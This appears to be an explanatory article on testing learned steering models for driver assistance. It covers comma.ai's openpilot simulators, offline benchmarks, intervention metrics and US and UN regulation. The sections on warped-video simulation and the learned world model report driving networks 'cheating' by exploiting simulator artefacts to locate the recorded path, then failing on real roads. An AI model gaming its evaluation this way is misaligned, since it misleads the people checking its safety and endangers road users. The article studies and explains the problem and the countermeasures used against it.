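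In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, made the same kind of calculation for fully automated cars and fatal crashes. With R as the chance of getting through one mile without a failure and C as the required confidence, the number of failure-free miles is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, with 96 deaths expected over that distance. The same fleet would need about 400 years.

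Waymo's training recordings cover 5.6 million miles. Even if a model had driven all of them without a death, its true death rate could still, by the rule of three, be as high as about 54 per 100 million miles, nearly 50 times the human rate.

The required distance is inversely proportional to the human death rate. At the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, it is 275 million miles; at a rate of 1.25, it would be 240 million. The distance also depends on which vehicles the human rate covers. Kalra and Paddock used all motor vehicles, including motorcycles, whose death rate is about 20 times the overall rate. Leaving out motorcycles would lower the human rate and increase the required distance.

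Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, lists further problems with the calculation. Any software update or change in road conditions may invalidate the miles driven before it, and the human baseline varies widely with circumstances. Another contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objects that developers already have reasons for confidence in a car, besides its mileage, before putting it on the road, so the useful question is how much failure-free driving adds to that confidence. The same contributor still finds the simple calculation worthwhile because it exposes claims of great safety that are based on far too little evidence.

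Developers can drive enough miles to test for less serious failures. Human drivers had 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so about 1.6 million miles without a crash would be enough to show that a car matches them. A developer who wanted to show that a steering model leaves its lane less than once in 100 hours would need about 300 hours of driving without a departure, all with the same software.

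## What did comma.ai need beyond recorded driving to build a working system?

comma.ai could put its steering models in a car, and the first one failed there within seconds. Hotz, writing as geohot in 2023, recalls that this steering-angle model drove for "maybe 10 seconds" on a highway. Then its errors added up and the car drifted to one side of the lane. The model showed some reluctance to cross the lane line, but it was unusable as driver assistance. On recordings it hasn't trained on, Hotz notes, such a model can still reach a very low error.

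### Adding lane lines

comma.ai's first remedy was a second model, which located the lane lines. The software combined the two:

steering angle = f_steer(image) − α · (left + right) / 2

Here f_steer is the original model, left and right are the positions of the two lines relative to the car, and α sets the strength of the correction. Positions to the right and steering to the left are positive. In a lane 3.7 metres wide, a centred car has lines at −1.85 and +1.85 metres. Their average is zero, so the software makes no correction to the original model's steering. If the car is 30 centimetres too far left, the lines are at −1.55 and +2.15 metres and the average is 0.3 metres. With α at 2° per metre, the software steers 0.6° further right than the original model would.

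This was roughly what comma.ai shipped in the first version of openpilot, its open-source driver-assistance software, which now supports over 300 cars according to its project page, *openpilot*. The lane model couldn't steer a car by itself, especially around turns. But it measured the car's position separately in each image, so it could correct the drift that built up under the steering model.

Lane lines were harder to label than steering. A sensor in the car measures the steering angle, but no sensor measures lane lines, and people don't always agree on what counts as one. Hotz calls lane lines the company's "original sin", because comma.ai had set out to learn driving from human examples alone. Schäfer (2024), in *Autonomy*, adds that openpilot also predicted the path a human would drive, but for years used it only where the lane lines were unclear. When openpilot relied on that path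 alone, the car could drift out of its lane.

Even labels that came from sensors could be wrong. In 2017, openpilot steered slightly too far right for months, and nobody at comma.ai could explain it. At the time, the company's only training metric was error on held-out recordings, and it had no closed-loop tests in simulation. The cause was the gyroscope that helped reconstruct each car's path. Its readings shifted in the same direction on nearly every device as the device warmed up, which skewed the training paths in the same direction. The held-out recordings presumably had the same skew, in which case a model that reproduced it would have scored well.

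In October 2020, drivers complained that openpilot crossed the inner lane line in long bends at night. The software that reconstructed the car's motion from video had treated the moving edge of the headlight beam as a fixed feature of the road, so the recorded paths were wrong in those bends.

### A simulator made of warped video

Hotz describes the remaining problem as finding a way for a model to learn to correct its position without lane lines. Training required examples of the right steering for a car that was already out of position. comma.ai built a simulator from its recordings to provide them. In March 2021, it released the first openpilot model that could steer well without being told to stay between lane lines, though users had to turn it on themselves.

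The model receives a frame and outputs a path in metres, and separate control software calculates the steering angle needed to follow it. In the simulator, a simple physics program then moves the car, and the simulator warps the next recorded frame to look as if the camera had moved with it. Like NVIDIA's warp, this one treats the scene as flat ground, so it is adequate only for small movements.

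During training, comma.ai added random disturbances that pushed the simulated car off course. The correct answer was always the path the human had driven, as seen from the car's new position. The model therefore had to learn to steer back to that path, even from 10 centimetres off centre.

#### Cheating

The new model drove well in the simulator and failed on the road. The simulator warps the frame more the further the simulated car is from the human's path, and not at all when the car is on it. So the model could find the right path from the size and direction of the distortion, which is much easier than working out where a person would drive. A real camera produces no such distortion, so in a real car the model always behaved as if it were already on the right path and never made corrections.

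comma.ai calls this cheating. NVIDIA's team had run into the same thing with its own warped video, as described earlier. Simulated driving is usually a stricter test than a recording, but in this case the model had found a way to pass the stricter test too.

A simulator without visible flaws would have been very hard to build, so comma.ai tried to make the model unable to detect them. It split the model into a vision network, which reduces each input to a summary of 1,024 numbers, and a smaller policy network, which turns the summaries into a path. The company first trained the vision network on ordinary, unwarped recordings, then froze it and trained a new policy network in the simulator.

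This wasn't enough, because the summary still contained information about the warp. comma.ai therefore added a penalty for information to the vision network's training. In its usual form, the total looks like this:

penalty = path error + β · KL( q(z | image) ‖ p(z) )

The summary is z, and q is the distribution of summaries the network produces for a given image. The KL divergence measures how far q is from a fixed distribution p that doesn't depend on the image. It is zero when the summary contains no information about the image, and every detail the network keeps raises it. A bend in the road is worth keeping because it reduces the path error, but warping isn't, because the ordinary recordings contain none. If the weight β is too low, traces of the warp survive, and if it is too high, the network starts to discard information about the road.

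The 2025 paper by Goff and colleagues does the same job by adding random noise to the summary, which limits it to about 700 bits. An uncompressed colour picture of 256 by 128 pixels takes up 786,432 bits, so very little gets through. The capacity of each number in the summary is

½ · log₂(1 + signal power / noise power)

so a number whose noise is as strong as its signal carries half a bit.

With the penalty in place, the model also worked on the road. In July 2022 comma.ai made this kind of steering the default, and openpilot stopped using lane-line positions in its driving decisions. Hotz wrote the following year that the company's software for producing training labels still used lanes. comma.ai was as cautious in releasing speed control as it had been with steering, and *openpilot 0.9.0* introduced an experimental mode that users again had to switch on.

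### An outside copy

comma.ai publishes openpilot's code and the structure of its driving model, but not the training process or most of the data. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Level 2 Autonomous Driving on a Single Device*, tried to rebuild the model anyway. A Level 2 system is driver assistance that steers and controls speed while the human must supervise throughout. Their copy, OP-Deepdive, has nearly the same structure as the original and outputs five possible paths for the next ten seconds, each with a confidence value.

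For training they used 80% of comma2k19, which is about 27 hours of driving. comma.ai had reported using a million minutes, over 600 times as much. Chen and colleagues then scored both models on the remaining 20%:

| Measure | OP-Deepdive | openpilot's model | Human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path error, 0 to 10 m ahead | 0.45 m | 0.44 m | |
| Path error, 30 to 50 m ahead | 2.34 m | 3.43 m | |
| Sideways part of the error, 30 to 50 m ahead | 0.37 m | 0.68 m | |
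| Average jerk | 4.80 m/s³ | 2.22 m/s³ | 0.32 m/s³ |
| Highest jerk | 24.0 m/s³ | 10.8 m/s³ | 2.3 m/s³ |

The copy has a lower path error than the product at all but the shortest distances, but its path has more than twice as much jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Neither figure measures how a car would ride, because openpilot processes the path further before it sends commands.

OP-Deepdive had an advantage on comma2k19 because the whole dataset comes from the same 20 kilometres of highway, so the test drives covered roads it had trained on. openpilot's model had also probably learned to steer back towards a good path, which can raise its offline error. Both models did badly on the city streets of nuScenes. The error of openpilot's model at 30 to 50 metres was 11.4 metres, at least partly because nuScenes has only two usable frames a second. Further training on that data reduced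 the error to 6.3 metres, compared with 6.5 for OP-Deepdive.

Chen and colleagues installed their copy of the model alongside the original in a Lexus ES, and the two predicted similar paths. For safety, they ran the software in a mode that makes predictions without controlling the car, so the test was still offline even though it took place on a live road. They describe the copy as on par with the original. That seems fair for predicted paths on highways, but the road test doesn't show that the copy could have kept the car in its lane, even briefly.

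The comma.ai model was trained only on recordings, and the company expected that it would probably continue straight if given video of a car crossing the centre line. The model also seemed to infer the driver's intentions from the car's motion. For example, it predicted a stop well before the red light came into view.

The team also tested the unmodified openpilot on the road. It did well on highways and other simple roads but couldn't handle some complex urban ones, such as two-way streets without marked lanes, where a human had to step in to avoid a collision.

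### Three ways to train the same model

By 2025 comma.ai had two better simulators. The first, which Goff and colleagues call reprojective, estimates how far away each part of the picture is, places the pixels in three dimensions and redraws them from the car's new position. It therefore doesn't assume that poles and lorries lie flat on the road. But it must fill in whatever was hidden from the original camera, and it gets reflections and headlights wrong at night. Other drivers don't react if the simulated car swerves towards them. The flaws grow with distance from the recorded path, so comma.ai usually kept the car within four metres of it. Even then, the model could use the flaws to work out where the recorded path was.

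The second is a world model, a neural network that generates the video itself. It receives two seconds of past frames, the car's movements and one second of video from further ahead in the recording, then fills in the time between. Because the future frames show where the human driver ended up, the network can also produce a path back to that point from any position the simulated car has drifted into. This path serves as the correct answer when training the driving model, which receives no future frames.

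Goff and colleagues trained one driving model in each simulator and a third on recordings alone. They then tested all three in MetaDrive, a conventional computer-graphics simulator, starting each model slightly out of position. The offline test used 1,500 held-out clips.

| Test | Recordings only | Reprojective simulator | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline path error (MAE) | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |
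| Lane-centring tests passed | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Lane-change tests passed | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The model with the lowest offline error drives by far the worst. The offline errors differ by at most 9%, so someone choosing by them might have called the models nearly tied, but the driving results, 5 against 24 in 24 tests, are much too far apart to be luck. Unfamiliar graphics may have hurt this model more than the others, which had been trained with disturbances. But it failed in the same ways comma.ai had already seen in warped real video and in its cars.

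The two models trained in simulators both passed nearly all the tests. The tests are therefore of little use for choosing between models that can steer back on course, though they are good for catching one that can't. The paper covers only steering and leaves equivalent tests of speed control for later.

The world model also had a flaw. When the team commanded a half-metre sideways shift in 1,500 simulated drives, the car in the generated video moved less than that on average. A driving model trained there could learn that steering has a weaker effect than it really does, though the error was evidently too small to spoil the lane-centring results.

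### Learned simulation in the released software

comma.ai brought the world model into openpilot in two steps. *openpilot 0.10* (2025) used it to supply the correct path during training, in place of hand-tuned planning software, while the video still came from the reprojective simulator. In *openpilot 0.11* (2026), the world model generates the video too. The outside summary *comma.ai openpilot* dates that release to 17 March 2026.

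The world model behind version 0.11 has two billion weights and was trained on 2.5 million minutes (almost 42,000 hours) of video from customers' cars, about 5,700 times as much as the company published in 2016. The driving model is much smaller and takes in two seconds of video at five frames a second. Its training includes delayed steering, false steering and simulated slopes.

comma.ai believes this is the first robot sold to real users that trained entirely in a learned simulation. "Entirely" needs a small qualification, because the vision network still learns from recordings. And of course the simulator itself was made from recorded human driving. The company still depends on recordings, more than ever in terms of hours, but it now uses most of them to build a place where the model can make mistakes.

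The practical gain was mostly in speed control. The old simulator could move the car only slightly forwards or backwards from its recorded position, so the model was rarely trained to speed up or slow down to a sensible speed. On an empty highway, earlier versions might hold whatever speed they started with, such as 55 mph. comma.ai says the new version settles on a suitable speed much more reliably.

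Part of that fault had a less obvious cause, which was that comma.ai's simulation did not link the car's pitch to its acceleration. A real car's nose rises when it accelerates and dips when it brakes, and the model could exploit the missing link. After the team added it, 2 of 6 test runs settled on a good speed, compared with 0 of 9 before. With so few runs, a difference that large would appear by chance about one time in seven, but the explanation is plausible.

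In the announcement, comma.ai argues that a driving model won't cheat in a learned simulator as long as the model is smaller than the simulator, and that more data and computing will keep improving the pictures. The claim about pictures has some support, since larger world models and more video did produce better images in the company's tests. The claim about cheating is more speculative, because comma.ai's models have so far found flaws that its engineers had missed.

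### From a path to a turning wheel

A good path is no use if the car doesn't follow it, and openpilot has to work in cars that respond quite differently to the same command. The July 2022 release introduced a new steering controller for some Toyota, Hyundai and Kia models. It calculates the force to apply to the steering wheel roughly as

torque = k · (a_turn + a_bank) + friction + correction

where a_turn is the sideways acceleration the path requires, a_bank is the effect of gravity on a sloping road, and the last term responds to any remaining error. comma.ai estimates k and the friction for each type of car from recent drives by its customers.

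The delay between a command and the car's response varies as well. At 108 km/h, a delay of 0.2 seconds means the car travels six metres before it starts to turn. Since version 0.10, openpilot has measured this delay while driving and adjusted for it. A later release in 2026 added a standard test that drivers can run on a straight, level road at 20 and 30 mph. openpilot commands the car to move gently to one side and back, then to weave smoothly, and records how it responds. A Tesla Model Y followed the weave closely, but a Kia EV6 couldn't turn its wheel fast enough, a difference that no score on a public recording would measure.

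The software also has to keep running. In the statistics comma.ai published with the July 2022 release, the previous version of openpilot had been engaged for 11,557 hours and had shut off abruptly 35 times, or once every 330 hours. The company's goal was once every 1,000 hours. The shutdowns had causes such as a device restarting on the road or a fault in communication with the car. These figures don't count bad steering.

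A separate circuit board checks every command against fixed safety rules before the car receives it. Because openpilot needs a human to supervise it, a second camera watches the driver. A 2026 release improved the detection of phones in drivers' hands. On the same 71 devices, phone use with openpilot engaged fell significantly after the release, but the company compared only the weeks before and after and had no control group. comma.ai released a later version, 0.11.2, on 23 October 2026.

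### Half the distance

For evidence from real roads, Goff and colleagues released both simulator-trained models to a group of 500 openpilot users and collected about two months of driving:

| | Reprojective simulator | World model |
|---|---|---|
| Trips | 47,047 | 40,026 |
| Share of time engaged | 27.63% | 29.92% |
| Share of distance engaged | 48.10% | 52.49% |

openpilot covered about half the distance in less than a third of the time. From these shares, the cars were moving roughly two and a half times as fast with openpilot engaged as without it, which suggests that people used it mainly on faster roads.

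Hundreds of people who had no obligation to use the software let it steer on tens of thousands of trips. That is much better evidence of a working product than any result in MetaDrive, because a model that drifted out of its lane after ten seconds would be unlikely to get that much use.

It measures how much drivers use the system, however, and is weak evidence of safety. Goff and colleagues chose it because drivers are expected to take over from a Level 2 system occasionally, so a takeover isn't necessarily a failure. But a version that needs a takeover every 10 kilometres and one that needs it every 100 would be engaged for almost the same share of the distance if drivers switched the system back on within a few seconds each time. Drivers also choose where to engage it, and will tend to avoid the roads where it does badly. If one model's users took more highway trips, that alone could explain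 a gap of four percentage points. The paper doesn't describe assigning drivers to the two models at random.

Drivers also engage a system more when they trust it, whether or not that trust is justified. On 21 September 2026, NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened a preliminary investigation into openpilot and about 30,000 comma.ai devices. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that the investigation concerns five crashes into stopped or slow-moving vehicles, which killed three people and injured 11. The regulator's early view is that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles."

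That is not a finding of fault. The Chinese trade publication 汽车商业评论 (2026), in *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查*, points out that a device can be switched on without openpilot controlling the car. In some car models, openpilot only steers and the manufacturer's cruise control brakes. Many owners also run modified versions of the software.

The 2025 comparison tested lane centring and lane changes in simulation, and a conventional cruise-control program handled the speed on the road, so the comparison did not cover stopping for a vehicle ahead. comma.ai worked on stopped vehicles separately. For version 0.10, it found that training for detecting vehicles ahead had ignored 78% of low-speed frames. It cut that share to 52% and checked the new model's detection in 25 simulated approaches to a stationary car.

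## Why are these results called benchmarks and not evidence of a production system?

Most researchers who published steering scores on comma.ai's recordings were making only a benchmark claim, which is that one method predicts the driver's steering better than another given the same data, split and score. They weren't building a product like openpilot.

*Learning Label Encodings for Deep Regression* (2023) uses steering data purely as a benchmark. It studies how a neural network should represent a number it outputs, and steering angles are one of its test cases. On 45,500 road images from southern California, the new method had a mean absolute error of 2.94, apparently in degrees, compared with 3.11 for an earlier method and 4.24 for the standard version of PilotNet. The gap between the two best methods is far larger than the reported margins of 0.01, so the result is good evidence about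 how to represent numbers. The images seem to be the ones whose publisher told users never to pilot a car with software trained on them, but that warning doesn't weaken the claim, because testing it didn't require a car.

Santana and Hotz released the comma.ai recordings "to stimulate further research". Eraqi and colleagues, who tested their method on the recordings, wanted to provide "a baseline performance for future works to benchmark against". They noted that NVIDIA had trained PilotNet on about 72 hours of driving that was not public. Outsiders therefore couldn't repeat NVIDIA's experiment, in which the network steered a real car. Anyone could repeat Eraqi's test, but it involved no driving, and the team left checking the method in simulation to future work.

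### Two claims that went further

Eraqi's abstract also reports "a more stable steering by 87%". The figure is the drop in whiteness, the team's smoothness measure (lower is smoother), from 65.8 for a simple network to 8.2 for the best one. The team sampled the video only twice a second, so the measure couldn't detect a steering wheel that shook ten times a second. The data support a claim about smoother predictions on an hour of recorded driving, but they don't establish that a car would have steered more steadily.

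Chi and Mu's version of PilotNet had a larger error than three other networks on Udacity's official test recording, which they thought might show that PilotNet "has limitation in deep driving task". But the recording is very short, and they used only the middle camera's images, so their copy lacked NVIDIA's side-camera training. They also reported no road test of their copy or their own network. Their results support only the claim that their copy of PilotNet predicted one driver's steering less accurately than their own network did. They acknowledged that "a number of challenges" remained before anyone could use the technique in real cars.

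Guan and colleagues recommend keeping claims from different kinds of tests separate. Their 2026 survey lists 20 representative methods and benchmarks with the evidence for each, and only the entry for PilotNet, from 2016, mentions driving on a real road. The list shows that little of the published research relies on road tests. It is weak evidence of how much road testing companies do, because the survey left out commercial systems that had published too few technical details.

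### What a recording leaves untested

In most of computer vision, a benchmark is closer to the final use than it is in driving. A program that labels photographs in a test will also label photographs in a product, and its answers don't change the next photograph. Codevilla and colleagues call driving "inherently active" because the driver interacts with the world and other road users. A steering product also has parts that a recording doesn't test.

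The delay between a picture and the car's response, including the time a network takes to compute an angle, doesn't affect the network's score on a recording. Suppose a network matches the driver's angle exactly in every frame, so its offline error is zero, but the wheels of a real car respond 0.3 seconds late. Going into a bend with a 500-metre radius at 108 km/h, the car travels nine metres before it begins to turn. From then on, it points about 1° too far towards the outside of the bend. If nothing corrects this, the car moves outwards by about half a metre every second and starts to leave its lane within two seconds.

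The controller and the steering motor can fail too. If the motor is too weak for a tight bend, the car will run wide even if the network's path is perfect. The controller and motor can also hide the network's faults. Bojarski and colleagues' 2020 PilotNet paper describes a predicted path that sometimes jumped back and forth between frames because of mislabelled training data. The test car still drove reasonably well because it smoothed out the jumps. When the team later improved the controller to follow the predicted path more closely, other weaknesses in the network's predictions became visible.

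A product also has to work with cameras that are mounted slightly differently. If a camera points 1° too far left, a point 30 metres ahead appears about half a metre too far to the right, and the network may steer towards the wrong place. NVIDIA's software warps every image to a standard camera position, 1.47 metres above the rear axle and 1.77 metres in front of it. The correction can't be perfect, because one camera may capture road that is hidden from another.

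The surroundings can also change after the recording. NVIDIA prepared a car for a public demonstration in Las Vegas in January 2017, using training data recorded on the course during an unusually rainy spell. The car drove worse when the sun came out, and it failed to stay in its lanes after the organisers changed the fencing and banners around the course. The team had to retrain the network on site with new recordings. A test on more footage from the rainy days could easily have missed both problems.

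The other drivers in a recording were responding to the human driver and can't respond to the model. If the model drifts half a metre towards a motorcyclist in the next lane, the recorded motorcyclist rides on unaffected. On a real road, the motorcyclist might brake hard, and the driver behind might fail to brake. Guan and colleagues describe a recorded path as one human's response to one history of interactions, and note that a small departure from it may make the rest of the path impossible.

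A driver-assistance system must also recognise when it can't cope and return control to the driver in time. DAVE, a small robot that preceded PilotNet, tended to drive towards the sun when it was low. A product with that fault should detect the glare and warn the driver. The usual steering scores don't test this, because the network must give an angle for every frame and gets no credit for declining.

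Finally, a recording can't test whether a supervising driver stays alert, because the recorded driver was steering. After an hour of faultless lane keeping, a supervising driver may start reading messages and miss the moment when the car needs help. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the UN's rules for driver assistance, says that the better a system is, the more likely drivers are to trust it and stop supervising. A more accurate steering model could therefore make drivers less attentive. The regulation also says that monitoring systems can detect physical signs of inattention but can't directly assess whether a driver is mentally engaged.

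### How NVIDIA counted interventions

Testing a system on the road exercises all of these parts together, and the usual way to score it is to count how often a human has to take over. In the 2016 PilotNet paper, Bojarski and colleagues turned such a count into a percentage, which they called autonomy:

autonomy = (1 − 6N / T) × 100

Autonomy, as a percentage, is (1 − 6N/T) × 100, where N is the number of interventions and T is the length of the test in seconds. Each intervention counts as six seconds because the team assumed a person would need that long to take control, return the car to the centre of the lane and switch the system back on. With 10 interventions in 600 seconds, autonomy is (1 − 60/600) × 100 = 90%.

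NVIDIA used the formula in its simulator, on about three hours and 100 miles of recorded routes in New Jersey. An intervention occurred whenever the simulated car was more than a metre from the centre of the lane. On the road, the team measured the share of time the car steered itself, which gave the 2016 result of about 98%.

A percentage makes very different systems look similar. The table converts average times between interventions into autonomy.

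| Average time between interventions | Autonomy |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 90% |
| 5 minutes | 98% |
| 6 minutes (10 km at 100 km/h) | 98.3% |
| 5 hours (500 km at 100 km/h) | 99.97% |

The last two rows correspond roughly to PilotNet's progress. Early versions steered about 10 kilometres of highway between interventions, and by 2020 PilotNet steered about 500. That fiftyfold improvement would have raised autonomy by less than two percentage points. By then, NVIDIA's team had switched to the mean distance between failures, which is the distance driven divided by the number of failures.

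This measure also has problems. NVIDIA's highway figure left out highway splits and merges. Failures also become rarer as a system improves, which makes the average less certain. On a trip from New Jersey to North Carolina and back, at times in heavy rain and darkness, PilotNet needed one highway intervention in about 1,300 kilometres. If interventions occur independently at a constant rate, this result is compatible with a true average of anywhere from about 230 to 50,000 kilometres between interventions.

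### California's intervention reports

Since 2014, California has required companies that test automated vehicles on its public roads to report disengagements. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) uses this term for interventions in which a safety driver takes control because of a technical failure or another concern. According to the DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), the test vehicles covered more than 9 million miles in the 12 months to 30 November 2025.

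It is tempting to divide each company's miles by its disengagements and rank the results, but the department states that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". One reason to avoid such rankings is that some roads are much harder than others. Consider two hypothetical companies that each drive 100,000 miles:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Highway miles | 10,000 | 90,000 |
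| Highway disengagements | 1 | 18 |
| City miles | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| City disengagements | 90 | 20 |
| Disengagements per 1,000 highway miles | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Disengagements per 1,000 city miles | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Disengagements per 1,000 miles overall | 0.91 | 0.38 |

Company A has half as many disengagements per mile as Company B on both kinds of road. Its overall rate is still more than twice as high, because it does most of its testing in the city.

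Safety drivers also differ in how readily they take over. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble will report more disengagements than one that gives the car time to recover, although its testing is probably safer. The best systems may be missing from the figures, because companies don't have to report disengagements for vehicles that operate under a deployment permit. The reports also leave out simulation, private roads and testing in other states. They don't cover Level 2 systems either, so they offer no comparison for openpilot's field data.

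In February 2026 the department said it expected to replace disengagement reports that year. The proposed reports would cover traffic violations, system failures, vehicles that get stuck, crashes and miles travelled. They would also include hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph, defined as braking at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second that slows the vehicle by 3 m/s or more. Unlike a takeover, hard braking is identified by measurement and not by a safety driver's judgement, but the count would include cases where braking hard was the right response.

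### What regulators ask for

Regulators want several kinds of evidence because no feasible amount of test driving could by itself show that fatal crashes are rare enough. The kinds listed in the table do not include low prediction error on recordings of human driving.

| Rules | Systems covered | Main evidence | Role of simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171 | Driver assistance (Level 2) | Audit of documents, track and public-road tests, monitoring in use | Allowed for scenarios that are hard to reproduce, if the tools are credible |
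| UN rules of 2026 | Automated driving | Safety case, audited safety management, simulation, track and road tests, monitoring in use | Part of the required evidence, if the tools are credible |
| US crash-reporting order | Both | Reports of crashes on public roads | None |

UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance systems, entered into force in September 2024. It applies to type approval, in which an authority assesses a vehicle model before the manufacturer can sell it. The driver remains responsible throughout. The system must check that the driver's hands are on the wheel, their eyes are on the road, or both, and it must stop the car if the driver ignores its warnings. Some requirements are hard to verify by testing a car, so authorities assess the system's design instead, for example by analysing how it controls the vehicle.

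The regulation has an annex on judging the credibility of simulation tools. Applied Intuition, which sells such tools, explains in its blog post *Navigating DCAS Regulations* that manufacturers should normally carry out the prescribed tests physically. They can use virtual tests for certain scenarios that are difficult to reproduce, once the tools have passed a credibility evaluation. A simulator built from recorded driving could presumably qualify, but an authority has good reason to check it first, because NVIDIA's and comma.ai's models both learned to exploit flaws in simulators of that kind.

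Evidence from the road is still thin even for approved systems. In January 2026 a UN working party discussed a new version of Regulation 171, which would allow more hands-off driving and more manoeuvres that the system starts itself. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*, China's representative asked whether anyone had shown that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question. The chair of the group behind the changes replied that each version added new uses and wasn't meant to fix faults in the previous one. The working party's chair said the working party would welcome safety data from all delegations. It then sent the new version to a vote in June.

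#### Automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted its first worldwide rules for systems that do all the driving. One text, UN Regulation 185, sets out how authorities approve such vehicles. The other, a global technical regulation, takes effect through each country's own rule-making, as the law firm Sidley explained in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

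The manufacturer has to show that the system drives at least as well as a competent human and poses no unreasonable risk. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) calls this approach a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe, with evidence for each step. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists simulation, track testing and real-world trials among the required evidence, and says virtual tools must meet strict credibility criteria. Sidley's analysis of the draft notes that authorities can also demand demonstrations, audits or further tests.

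These rules require recordings of the system's own driving. Each vehicle must store safety-relevant data, and the manufacturer must continue to monitor and report performance once the vehicles are on the road. If a steering model drifts out of its lane in the rain, the vehicle's log can show it, whereas comma.ai's 2016 files can only show what a human driver did.

UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after adoption, but many practical details were still unsettled. Officials were drafting guidance on what counts as good evidence, with the next version due in September 2026. They were also discussing whether virtual tests could replace physical ones in other vehicle regulations. GlobalAutoRegs lists credibility levels and safety margins among the open questions. The FIA, which represents motoring organisations as well as motor sport, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global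 Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but called them a beginning "rather than the definitive validation of this technology".

#### Crash reports in the United States

The main US reporting rule applies after a system is on the road. Under an order that NHTSA first issued in 2021, companies must report certain crashes if a Level 2 or automated system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. This includes crashes where the driver took over two seconds before impact. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving* lists the criteria as a death, a trip to hospital or the involvement of a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* adds airbag deployment. The order was due to expire in April 2026, but NHTSA has kept it in force and is seeking to extend it.

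These reports record what happened when real drivers used a system in ordinary traffic, which no benchmark can do. But they give the number of crashes and not the miles driven, so a company with ten crashes may have a safer system than one with two. NHTSA also warns that under earlier versions of the order, companies sometimes labelled Level 2 systems as automated ones, or automated systems as Level 2.

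Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* objects that companies can have three things withheld from the public: the software version, the description of the crash, and whether the car was in conditions its system was meant to handle. The missing version number is a serious gap for learned steering because an update can replace the whole network. Without it, nobody outside the company and the regulator can tell whether two crashes involved the same steering model.
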